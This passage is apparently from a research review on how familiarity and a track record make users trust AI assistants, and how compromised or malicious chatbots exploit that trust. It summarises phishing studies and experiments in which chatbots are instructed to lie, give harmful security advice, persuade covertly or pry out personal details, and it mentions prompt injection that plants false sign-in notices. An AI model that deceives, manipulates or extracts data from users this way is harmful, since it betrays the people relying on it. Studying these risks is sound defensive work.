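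Expertise is probably the most important of these in daily use. People consult an assistant because it knows things they do not, and the nurses who noticed the overdose gave the same reason for trusting Dr Smith. Expertise has the most influence when the user cannot judge the answer, as with a computer command, a legal form or a medical dose. It doesn't entitle the assistant to the user's password or money, but it can make a dangerous step look technically necessary.

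The company's name matters more for requests to sign in, such as the false Microsoft account alert in Copilot's summary. Bukhsh and colleagues' finding about Gmail and LinkedIn fits this, since people use those accounts all the time. The name should help an attacker much less when the request concerns another company. A warning in Copilot about a photo-storage account, for example, depends on the assistant's reputation for reading emails correctly.

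The user gives the assistant a subordinate role, and the experiments with bossy robots suggest that users would resist direct orders from it. But a subordinate is entitled to ask for whatever the job requires. Someone who has told an agent to book a flight expects it to ask for a card number or an approval, and refusing would mean abandoning a task they started themselves. Wright and colleagues' result about choice suggests that such a request, presented as optional, may work better than an order.

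If this is right, compliance should depend heavily on how well the harmful request fits the kind of authority the assistant has. Users may follow a repair command because the assistant seems expert, a sign-in notice because it carries the company's name, and an approval request because it fits the task in progress. None of these reasons applies to a sudden instruction to send money to a stranger, so I expect far fewer users to follow it, unless the attacker first ties it to an invoice or purchase the user already has in mind. No experiment has yet compared these requests within one assistant.

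## Familiarity: messages from friends and repeated use of an assistant

People follow a link from a friend much more readily than one from a stranger, even though the friend has no authority over them and may know nothing about computers. Researchers have measured this effect in phishing between people. With AI assistants, they have mostly measured how repeated use over five days to eight weeks changes people's feelings, opinions and openness.

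### A sign-in page sent by a friend

The clearest experiment took place at Indiana University in April 2005. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used a simple program to collect lists of friends from public pages on social network sites, and quickly recorded tens of thousands of relationships. They matched the names against the university's address book and chose students aged 18 to 24 who had made a lot of personal information public.

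Students in the main group received an email that seemed to come from a friend. The researchers had forged the sender's address, which does not require access to the friend's account. A link in the email led to a page that asked for the student's university username and password, although its web address clearly did not belong to the university. The page did not store passwords, but it checked each one with the university's sign-in service so that the researchers counted only people who entered a working username and password. A comparison group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

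Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered their credentials, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who received one from a stranger. The 95% confidence intervals were 68–76% and 9–23%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

In the Indiana figures, a student who ignored a message from an unknown sender counts as a refusal, even if they never considered whether it was safe. Some of the friend's influence may therefore have come from getting students' attention rather than their trust. Users of an assistant already read the answers they ask for, so familiarity has less to add, and an estimate that borrows the Indiana figures could overstate its effect.

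Trust probably played a part too, because many students missed signs of fraud after they had clicked. After a successful sign-in, students saw a false server-overload message with instructions to try again later. Some returned and entered their passwords more than 80 times, even though the wrong web address was visible each time. When the researchers revealed the experiment, many students were convinced that someone had broken into their email accounts, because they could think of no other way for a message to carry a friend's name. A user could make a similar mistake by assuming that everything in an assistant's window comes from the assistant.

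The friend's gender also made a difference, mainly for men. Men complied 68% of the time when the message seemed to come from a woman and 53% when it seemed to come from a man. For women, the figures were 76% and 78%. Men have no obvious reason to think their female friends more honest, so curiosity or eagerness to reply may explain some of the compliance. A notice from an assistant has little of that social appeal.

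The results also varied by field of study. None of the 17 science students in the comparison group entered a password, but 77 of the 96 who heard from a friend did. Among technology students who heard from a friend, only 36% entered one, according to Jagatic and colleagues. These subgroups are small, but the science students' results suggest that people who are careful with strangers may still trust a message from a friend.

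The 72% rate is not a reliable estimate for today, because the researchers deliberately chose students with a lot of public information, as a real attacker might, and few people in 2005 knew how easy it was to forge a sender's name. The published version of *Social Phishing* also mentions an experiment at the West Point military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from an invented colonel. That experiment measured clicks rather than passwords given, but it shows that a stranger who claims a high rank can also get most people to act.

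### Phishing from colleagues' hijacked accounts

An attacker who takes over an employee's email account can write to colleagues from the employee's real address, without forging anything, and receive their replies. This resembles a compromised assistant more closely than the Indiana experiment does, because the attacker uses a channel that the recipient already trusts. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, looked for such attacks among 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organisations.

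The attackers succeeded far less often than the Indiana researchers. Seventeen of the hijacked accounts led to the takeover of at least 23 more. The attackers had written to 41,740 people in the same organisations as the hijacked accounts, so they gained about one new account for every 1,800 colleagues contacted. Among the attackers who took over further accounts, the median was one for every 542 colleagues, and the most successful gained one for every 26.

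These rates understate how often people submitted their passwords. Ho and colleagues counted a success only if the attacker went on to send phishing emails from the new victim's account. They therefore missed victims whose passwords the attacker sold or quietly used to read email, as well as victims at other organisations.

The attackers also made little use of familiarity. Only 44 of the 154 seem to have focused on people the account's owner had recently written to. Another 63 wrote mainly to people with no close connection to the owner, and 39 wrote widely within the organisation. The researchers grouped the emails into 180 incidents, of which only 13 used details specific to the recipient or organisation. Three addressed recipients by name. Most of the emails were about a supposed problem with the recipient's account or a supposed newly shared document, and could have been sent to almost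 anyone.

This study shows that access to a trusted channel can produce very few victims per message when the attacker writes carelessly. It does not show that familiarity has a weak effect, because recipients saw a name from another department of a large company rather than a friend's name, and nobody sent the same emails from strangers for comparison. An attacker who reaches people through their assistants may do better with less effort, because the assistant already has the user's name and details of their current work and can fit the request to them.

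Some recipients who doubted a message replied to ask about it, but their questions went to the attacker. Of the 154 hijacked accounts, 107 received at least one reply, and 27 of the attackers answered such questions with reassurance, such as "Yes I sent it to you". A compromised assistant could reassure its user in the same way if the planted instructions included a prepared answer.

### Familiar messages and expected places

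A message can also look familiar when the sender is not. For *Falling for Phishing* (Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar, 2021), 19 students at the University of Adelaide read 12 emails in a fictional man's inbox and explained their thoughts aloud. Each student saw a mix of genuine and phishing emails, including order confirmations, payment notices and password warnings. The researchers identified eleven influences on how people responded, including whether the title and body looked familiar and how likely the person thought they were to receive such an email.

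This is a risky way to judge an email, because an attacker can copy the familiar part and change only the link. The students' opinion of an email did not always match what they did with it, so someone might doubt a message and still respond. A role-play study of 19 people can identify such reasoning but cannot measure how common it is. Jayatilaka and colleagues also cite a larger body of phishing research, including a 2017 study by Moody and colleagues in which emails from a known sender made people significantly more susceptible.

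Where a message arrives can matter as much as how it looks. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 university students a message from an invented person with a link to party pictures. According to the results quoted in Schneier's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017), 20% of email recipients clicked, compared with 42.5% of Facebook recipients. Asked why they clicked, 34% mentioned curiosity, 27% said the message fitted what they expected, and 16% thought they might know the sender.

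The sender was a stranger in both cases, so friendship cannot explain the difference. People expect to see party pictures on Facebook, and they may also see a larger share of their messages there than in a crowded inbox. A personal assistant's reports of sign-in problems and requests for approval have the same advantage of appearing where users expect them.

### Five days with the same chatbot

People who often use a chatbot can come to feel that it knows them. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly turned to AI for emotional support, asking them to keep diaries for two weeks and then interviewing them. The researchers identified familiarity, which grew out of personalised answers, as one reason these users trusted the AI. They also found that its personal and positive language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were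 talking to a machine. The participants already chose to confide in AI every week, so they are probably more trusting than most users.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled trial in which Google DeepMind tested repeated use and personalisation. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first had no memory between sessions, the second received summaries of all earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire the participant had filled in before the trial.

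People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot. Their ratings of closeness averaged about 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at nearly the same rate, and willingness to take its advice rose about half as fast. Whether the chatbot remembered people from earlier sessions made no detectable difference to how quickly any of these ratings rose.

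Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. The researchers used another language model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose by about 0.16 a session with the chatbot without memory and by 0.25 with the one that had it. The memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the other group did, so they may not have noticed they were revealing more. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the groups' overall averages, 3.34 and 3.04, narrowly missed statistical significance.

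Users who are more open with an assistant may reveal information that an attacker wants. An attacker who later gains access to the assistant can also use the personal details users have shared to make a request more convincing. After the trial, participants in all groups found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. The average rating rose by 0.74 points, more than for any other attitude to chatbots that the researchers asked about.

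By the end of the trial, participants were also more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen both in the group whose chatbot had a memory and in the group whose chatbot did not. This could weaken an important protection, since asking a colleague or friend is often the easiest way to check a strange request independently. But the conversations were about relationships, and someone who would rather discuss a quarrel with a chatbot may still call the bank about a payment.

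The rise in trust over the five days is less certain than the comparison between chatbots. The trial had no control group that went without a chatbot. The topic also changed between sessions, and later topics might have suited the chatbot better. The results leave out the roughly 10% of people who started the trial but did not finish it, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less.

### Impossible uses for a paperclip

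After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants had to list alternative uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and the rest were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal.

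People who had used the chatbot with a memory accepted an average of 0.12 more of the impossible suggestions than people who had used the one without (standard error 0.20, 95% confidence interval about −0.27 to 0.51). If memory made people less critical in this task, the effect was probably no larger than half a suggestion out of ten.

The task could not show the effect of repeated use, because the researchers ran it only once, after everyone had used a chatbot for five days, and had no newcomers for comparison. All three groups might have become less critical by the same amount.

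Most people also know that a paperclip will not slice bread, so the suggestion is closer to the nurses' Valium order than to an unfamiliar computer command. Some of the "impossible" suggestions were debatable. For example, a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, but a participant who accepted that suggestion because they knew this would have been counted as relying too much on the AI. Every participant also received the same suggestions, which did not draw on anything the chatbot had learned about them.

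However, the memory group accepted more of the plausible uses than the group whose chatbot had no memory, by about half a suggestion on average. That comparison was exploratory, but if it holds, a chatbot's memory makes people somewhat more willing to use its ideas without changing their resistance to absurd ones. This would matter for social engineering because a competent attacker would make a plausible request.

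### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a longer experiment, people used a chatbot for weeks, and its hidden attempts to persuade them had very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

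Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equaled 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

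This is good evidence against the idea that people gradually absorb whatever a familiar assistant tells them. It also supports a broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli accepts that AI is better than human experts at changing minds in experiments, but finds no sign that it does so in everyday life.

The effect may have been small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It could do so only when the user raised the subject, and most people probably have little reason to discuss one economic policy with an assistant. An attacker who wants a password would not have to wait for a particular topic, because the assistant could show a false sign-in notice after summarizing almost anything.

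The experiment also does not show how much familiarity added to the effect of the open conversation. People in the third group had used the chatbot before it tried to persuade them, and no group had the same conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The 21 points could therefore be due entirely to the arguments, or partly to trust built up beforehand.

### Why one harmful act may be easier to obtain than a changed opinion

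The covert chatbot argued against people's beliefs, whereas a well-chosen harmful request asks them to do something they already want to do. This may be the most important difference, because an attacker often doesn't have to change anyone's mind about anything they care about. The user in the photo-storage example wants to keep the account, and only has to believe the false notice that it needs verifying.

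How long a belief must last also matters. An opinion about economic policy draws on years of experience, party loyalty and conversations with other people, and any change in it has to last until the researchers measure it. A user who types a password into a false page needs to believe the request for perhaps half a minute, and doubts an hour later may come too late to prevent harm.

A small effect can also matter more for phishing than for political persuasion. A shift of one percentage point in opinion matters little unless an election is close. But if one user in a hundred obeyed a false sign-in notice, an attacker who reached 100,000 users would collect 1,000 passwords. An effect too small for a persuasion experiment to detect could still make an attack profitable.

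Experiments suggest that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. However, acting can take money or effort, while changing a survey answer takes neither. People might therefore resist acts more than opinions, and the 21 points might exaggerate what an open request can achieve.

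Those donors gave to a real charity after a conversation about it, so they had no fraud to detect. They also had no long history with the AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar evidence from Luettgau and colleagues, whose participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. People may trust a competent chatbot so quickly that months of use add little to that trust.

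A harmful request falls between the two kinds of persuasion in the eight-week experiment because the user can see the request, as in the open conversation, but not its purpose, as in the covert arguments. So neither the 1-point nor the 21-point result can be used as a compliance rate. The victims of the false "backup domain" described earlier did something harmful after one message from a bot, even though Tadepalli may well be right that AI has changed few political opinions outside experiments.

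### When familiarity helps people notice

Long use could also protect people. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year knows what its answers usually look like and what it has never asked for. A new user who is asked for a password has nothing to compare the request with and may assume that all assistants ask for one.

Knowing how often an assistant asks for a password best helps a user spot an attack when legitimate requests are rare. Suppose that attackers have tampered with one answer in 10,000, and that each of those answers asks for a password. If the assistant otherwise asks for a password in one answer out of 10,000, about half of all such requests are malicious, and a user who knows how rare they are has good reason to stop. If the assistant normally asks once in every 100 answers, only about 1% of the requests are malicious, and a malicious one will seem normal to an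 experienced user.

The Indiana researchers produced some evidence on odd requests by accident. They had planned a third message that a friend would seem to forward from a group of friends. Because of a programming error, students instead received a message that they themselves appeared to have sent to someone else. Some people took it for an email virus. Still, 139 of the 260 recipients (53%) entered their passwords, compared with 72% for the ordinary message from a friend. The oddness probably made some people suspicious, but the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had picked unusually well-connected students for this part.

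Wright and colleagues found that an invented shared history made people less vulnerable, which also supports the idea that familiarity helps detection. People know their own past, so they can recognise a false claim about it. Knowing their own affairs can help in the same way. Jayatilaka and colleagues cite research by Greene and colleagues at a government institute, where staff read the same cues in a phishing email differently depending on whether its story fitted their work. A false invoice is easier to recognise for someone who knows that the company has never used that supplier.

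In the hijacked-account study, people reported 1,694 of the 1,902 phishing emails. Nearly all the attackers wrote to more than 100 people, and an email counted as reported if just one of them was suspicious, so the figure does not measure what share of individuals noticed the fraud. Users of a compromised assistant may not have the protection of other recipients who could report the same request, because each may see a different one in a private window.

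Messages from a compromised assistant also lack many of the signs that give away someone impersonating a friend. Someone who hijacks a colleague's account has to imitate the colleague's style, but an attacker who plants instructions can let the assistant write in its usual style, as Permiso did with Copilot. An assistant with a memory may also get details about the user right.

Experienced users are also used to assistants gaining new features every few months, some of which involve unfamiliar requests. When dots gained the ability to sign in to websites through a password manager, a user who had never seen one ask for account access could reasonably have assumed the request was part of the update. Experienced users may also approve requests automatically out of habit.

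Familiarity should therefore have different effects on different requests. A long-time user is probably more likely than a newcomer to question an assistant's sudden request to send money to a stranger, and less likely to question a request for routine approval. An experiment could test this by showing two harmful requests, one ordinary and one unusual, to both new users and people who had used the same assistant for six months. Nobody has run that experiment. The closest studies use a single session instead of a long history, with a chatbot that first earns the participant's trust with good advice and then gives bad advice.

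## Chatbots that turn to harmful advice after a good start

If a record of good advice makes people trust an assistant, it should also make them easier to mislead when the advice turns bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this idea over a short series of conversations in four experiments. A chatbot gave people right or wrong advice in four conversations, then tried to change their minds in a fifth. A good record made the chatbot more persuasive, but only when people knew from another source that its earlier advice was right.

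### Four conversations, then a disagreement

In the first experiment, 123 students at an American university answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. Another was whether, in a room of 23 people, two of them are more likely than not to share a birthday. The researchers chose hard questions, and the students got 49% right on average, about the same as by guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

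Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the student had confidently got right and two the student had confidently got wrong. The chatbot argued for the right answer all four times with one group, twice with another, and never with the third. In all three groups, it agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

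In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student about a question the student had been very unsure about. It argued for the wrong answer with about half of the students.

People who are unsure may change their answer whatever anyone tells them, so the researchers estimated how often students would switch by chance. If *c* is a student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of switching is

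(1 − *c*) / 2.

The baseline formula assumes that a student who is certain never switches and one who has no idea switches half the time. Average confidence in the final question was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. No group answered that question again without advice, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

### What feedback changed

After giving four pieces of good advice, the chatbot persuaded students in 95% of final conversations. When it argued for a false answer in those conversations, it persuaded students 96% of the time, but this figure represents only 24 students. The chatbot that had been right half the time persuaded students in 80% of final conversations.

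Students still switched to the chatbot's answer in 61% of cases, even though they had just seen it fail all four previous times. This figure overstates the chatbot's harmful influence, because some of those students were accepting a true answer and, by the researchers' formula, about 40% would have switched anyway.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. The chatbot won about nine in ten final conversations whether it had been right always, half the time or never.

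Differences between the two groups of students could have caused this contrast, so in the third experiment the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the chatbot's task much harder. The final question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot always argued for the false answer. Only about 3% of students would have switched by chance.

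The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer in the final conversation. The baselines for the second and fourth experiments come from applying the same formula to the average confidence in each experiment.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students, true or false claim | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
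| 2: unsure students, true or false claim | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
| 3: confident students, false claim | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | 3% |
| 3: confident students, false claim | No | 38% | not tested | 48% | 3% |
| 4: confident adults, true or false claim | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | 5% |

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and need evidence of errors to lose it. The third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. Among students whose chatbot had always been right, 67% of those who saw the correct answers later accepted a falsehood, compared with 38% of those who did not see them. Each group had about 50 students, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Seeing the correct answers therefore made students more vulnerable when a reliable chatbot began giving bad advice, although it protected people whose chatbot had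 been unreliable.

This matters for personal assistants because users can easily check some of their work, such as whether a booking went through or a spreadsheet formula works. After a few months, users may have confirmed many successes. An attacker who then takes control of part of the assistant's output benefits from the trust those successes built. The user of a familiar assistant therefore probably resembles the 67% group more than the 38% group.

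The user is likely to find out too late that a request was harmful. A command that installs malware might also free up the disk space the user wanted, and the user would count it as another success.

Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" that gave an answer without reasons. These hints changed far fewer minds than conversations did (17% compared with 42%). But with feedback, hints worked 25% of the time when the source had always been right and 6% of the time when it had always been wrong. So people can learn to rely on a source without rapport, and an assistant may not need a friendly manner to benefit from its record.

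### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online and had some take advice from another participant and others from GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and nobody knew in advance whether their adviser was a human or a chatbot. Across all five conversations, people advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while those advised by a human ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time.

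Those averages include conversations in which the adviser agreed with what the person already thought. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the chatbot won 83% and the human advisers 50%.

The human advisers were not experts, and they argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, which contradicted their own earlier answer 48% of the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can persuade people better than a poorly informed stranger, but it does not compare an assistant with a doctor, a manager or a friend.

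Only the chatbot gained from a good record. In the final conversation, the always-right chatbot succeeded 90% of the time and the half-right one 55%. The always-right human advisers succeeded 51% of the time and the half-right ones 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the human advisers often defended true answers badly, so they got little credit for being right. One wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

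The chatbot had little trust left to gain. It won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the last after a perfect record, which is not a reliable increase. This comparison slightly favors the first conversation, because more of the chatbot's claims were true then and true claims were easier to defend. One adjustment for this difference gave an increase from 74% to 90%, which is probably real, but another gave weaker evidence of an increase. Months of use may therefore add little to people's trust.

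### How far a quiz resembles a harmful request

The students had almost nothing at stake. Jones and colleagues did not pay them for right answers, and a student who accepted a falsehood lost only a point in a quiz. Someone about to send money has more reason to stop and think. The researchers also told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, whereas an assistant's user can open another tab or call the bank. For these reasons, the success rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would succeed when users have more at stake.

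Students also spent very little time with the chatbot. In the first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so a student talked with it for about six minutes in total.

In one respect the quiz was harder for the chatbot than a real attack would be, because the students had already committed to an answer and the chatbot had to persuade them to change it.

People resisted falsehoods much better when they were confident in their own answer. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimate that true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones among people who were 90% confident, but had almost no advantage among people who were 50% confident. Being sure that a bank never asks for a password in a chat therefore gives a user some protection, but a user who has no idea what a computer command does has very little.

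Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the chatbot. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking clearly more than average did better than the average student, but only by about four percentage points.

### Security advice that turned harmful

A smaller experiment used much more realistic tasks. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The researchers, at the Universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada, told participants that they wanted to know how useful the chatbot was.

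Participants controlled a remote Windows computer through a web page, with the chatbot beside it. Their five tasks were to choose a password, install antivirus software, configure the firewall (which controls the computer's network connections), decide whether to encrypt the drive, and set the screen to lock itself. For the first three tasks, the chatbot was trained to give sound security advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it in the same window with a version they had trained to give harmful advice. They varied the order of the tasks, so each task came up in the sound part for some participants and in the harmful part for others.

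The harmful version recommended passwords of three or four characters and said long ones were outdated. It also suggested running several antivirus programs at once, opening two network ports that should have stayed closed, leaving the drive unencrypted, and turning off the screen lock.

Eight of the 15 people carried out all of the harmful advice, and four carried out some of it. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 harmful tasks in the way the chatbot advised. These counts do not quite match, because eight people following two pieces of advice and four following one would make 20 tasks. Participants therefore complied with about 53% or 67% of the harmful requests, depending on which count is right.

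Participants' prior knowledge mattered more than how technical the task was. Most distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock, because the risk of leaving customers' details on an open screen is obvious. More believed the advice to use two antivirus programs, which sounds safer than using one unless you know that they interfere with each other. Passwords were an exception. Most people have heard that short ones are weak, but the researchers suggest that participants had seen so many different password rules that they took this advice for another one.

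We cannot tell whether the good start helped the chatbot, because everyone received sound advice on the first three tasks and no comparison group got harmful advice from the beginning. Participants' trust also seemed to depend more on the current advice than on the order of the tasks.

The setting made compliance easier. The laptop held no real data, and the researchers had told participants not to use a password from their own lives, so harmful advice could not hurt them. Participants had no internet access, so they had to use the chatbot or rely on what they knew. They also knew that researchers were recording what they did, and the written tasks told them to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice. That instruction is not entirely artificial, because an employee whose company supplies a chatbot and says to use it is in much the same position.

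A sample of 15 people is too small to give a precise rate, even in a perfectly realistic experiment. Twelve of them followed at least some of the harmful advice, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96% for that share.

### Acting on advice they distrusted

The paper's title comes from its most useful result. Lit and colleagues describe five participants who gave the chatbot a low trust rating and ignored its advice, and four who gave it a very low rating but carried out the task anyway. This gives a rough estimate of *a* in the earlier formula, the share of people who notice a problem but still comply. Four out of nine is 44%, although with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. A low trust rating also doesn't show that someone noticed a problem, because a person can dislike a chatbot without seeing what is wrong with its advice.

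Some participants followed the advice because they had no other way to finish. One with no experience of firewalls followed the chatbot's instructions but reported "little confidence" in them. As far as this person could tell, refusing would have left a work laptop unprotected.

Other participants doubted the answer but had a reason to trust the setting. One thought the encryption advice was wrong but still gave the chatbot a middling rating, explaining, "I trust it because I was told to use it". The chatbot gained some authority from the employer in the scenario and from the researchers who were present.

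Another participant asked the chatbot for reasons and got none that seemed good, but still made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet, close to what the chatbot had suggested. Asking for reasons is a sensible check, but it only protects people who are prepared to reject the advice when the reasons are poor.

Accurate directions also made bad advice more believable. The researchers had trained both versions of the chatbot to describe the Windows menus correctly, and participants often judged it by whether a button was in the place it described. One man refused to turn off the screen lock, but his trust in the chatbot rose during that task, apparently because its directions had taken him to the right settings page. In an earlier trial with three people, wrong directions to menus had quickly damaged trust. A compromised assistant will usually give good directions, because the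 attacker changes only a small part of its output.

Students in the first quiz experiment behaved similarly. They rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, and then adopted its answer in 61% of final conversations. The quiz made them choose between two answers they knew little about, so they may have been making a reasonable guess more than obeying the chatbot. Unlike these students, a user can close the window instead of choosing.

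### Mistakes and deception look the same

Even people who notice bad advice may not realise that somebody is attacking them. Jones and colleagues asked students whether the always-wrong chatbot had made errors, and whether it had instructions to argue for wrong answers. The average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions, so the students found the innocent explanation about as likely as the true one.

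None of the participants in the laptop experiment realized that the chatbot was compromised. One participant noticed that the screen-lock advice was unsafe but assumed the chatbot was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. This was a natural explanation because the uncompromised version had also made mistakes, such as suggesting long delays before the screen locked.

Users who mistake an attack for an ordinary error may ignore one request and keep using the assistant. They are also unlikely to tell the security team, since they see no security problem to report.

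People also seem to reject individual answers without becoming wary of the chatbot that gave them. In the quiz without feedback, students resisted many of the early false claims because they contradicted answers the students felt sure of. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded students in 53% of the early disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. By the final conversation, both were equally persuasive. In the laptop experiment, two people strongly distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock, then rated the same chatbot higher when it recommended a weak password. An attacker whose first request fails may therefore be able to try again.

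### Chatbots that ask for personal details

The quiz and laptop experiments tested false advice. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that asked harmful questions. The researchers recruited 502 people online, who had all used chatbots before, and randomly assigned each person to one of twelve chatbots. The chatbots ran on three language models, and each followed one of four strategies.

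Ordinary chatbots had no special instructions. Direct chatbots asked for personal information at every turn. A third kind answered the user's question before asking for information, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. Reciprocal chatbots also answered first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and promises of confidentiality.

All three malicious strategies drew out much more information than the ordinary chatbots did, but the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal details in 85% of their conversations. A better comparison is with another 50 people, who saw an optional form promising a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% of them entered anything. Two of the malicious chatbots got 93% and 97.5% of people to reveal something, and those people answered more than 80% of the chatbot's direct questions. However,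 the form, unlike a conversation, had a button for continuing without giving any data.

Chatbots that helped people before asking for personal information got no more of it than the direct chatbots did. The comparison was imperfect, however, because in about half of their conversations the direct chatbots also helped before asking their first personal question, though they had not been instructed to. A single good answer may also be too short a track record to affect how much people reveal.

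People gave the most information to the direct chatbots and those that helped first, even though they saw these chatbots as riskier. People objected to the questions, which one person said felt like an interrogation, but many answered anyway. This resembles the laptop experiment, except that here some people lied instead of complying or refusing. Of the 40 people confirmed to have given false answers, 33 had talked to one of these two kinds of chatbot. False details are useless to an attacker, so counting everyone who answered would overstate the harm. The same would apply to a fake sign-in page if suspicious users typed in nonsense.

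The reciprocal chatbots collected less information, but it was more often true. People trusted them as much as the ordinary ones and were no more likely to report giving false details, and nobody who used one reported discomfort. This was probably the best strategy for an attacker who needs accurate answers, and it is close to how a friendly personal assistant already behaves. In the five-day trial, people opened up more to a chatbot with a memory, so a real assistant might collect even more.

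People gave a chatbot they had just started using information that could have exposed them to some harm outside the experiment. The stakes were low, though, because most of it was ordinary, such as age, country and hobbies. They revealed health conditions and income less often. Zhan and colleagues paid people to take part and asked them to chat, so some participants may have seen answering questions as part of the job. Their willingness to share details such as their age doesn't show that they would give a chatbot a one-time code.

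### Trust under repeated misleading explanations

An attacker who makes too many false claims might eventually lose the user's trust. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined this with 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong and came with what the researchers call adversarial explanations, which present a false answer as persuasively as possible. For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

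People based about two-thirds of their ratings on the explanation itself. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59, a difference that could be due to chance. They relied on their own knowledge in only about a fifth of cases, where they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

The result depended on how hard the questions were, as the laptop experiment would suggest. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 compared with 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions.

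Average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start of the session to about 4.5 near the end, even though three-quarters of the 40 questions had wrong answers. Fan and colleagues also found that the previous question made almost no difference to how people rated the next one, which supports the idea that people judge each answer rather than the adviser.

The decline was much steeper after runs of answers that people had correctly recognized as wrong. Trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one such answer and about 2.0 after ten in a row. It was above 5.8 after ten right answers in a row that people had trusted.

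These figures probably exaggerate how much people changed their minds. An attack counted as detected whenever someone rated a wrong answer 3 or lower. A person who distrusts all AI rates everything low, which produces long runs of "detected" attacks followed by another low rating, without learning anything during the session. People who trust AI produce the opposite pattern. Some of the decline may be real, but the comparison mixes changes within each person with differences between people.

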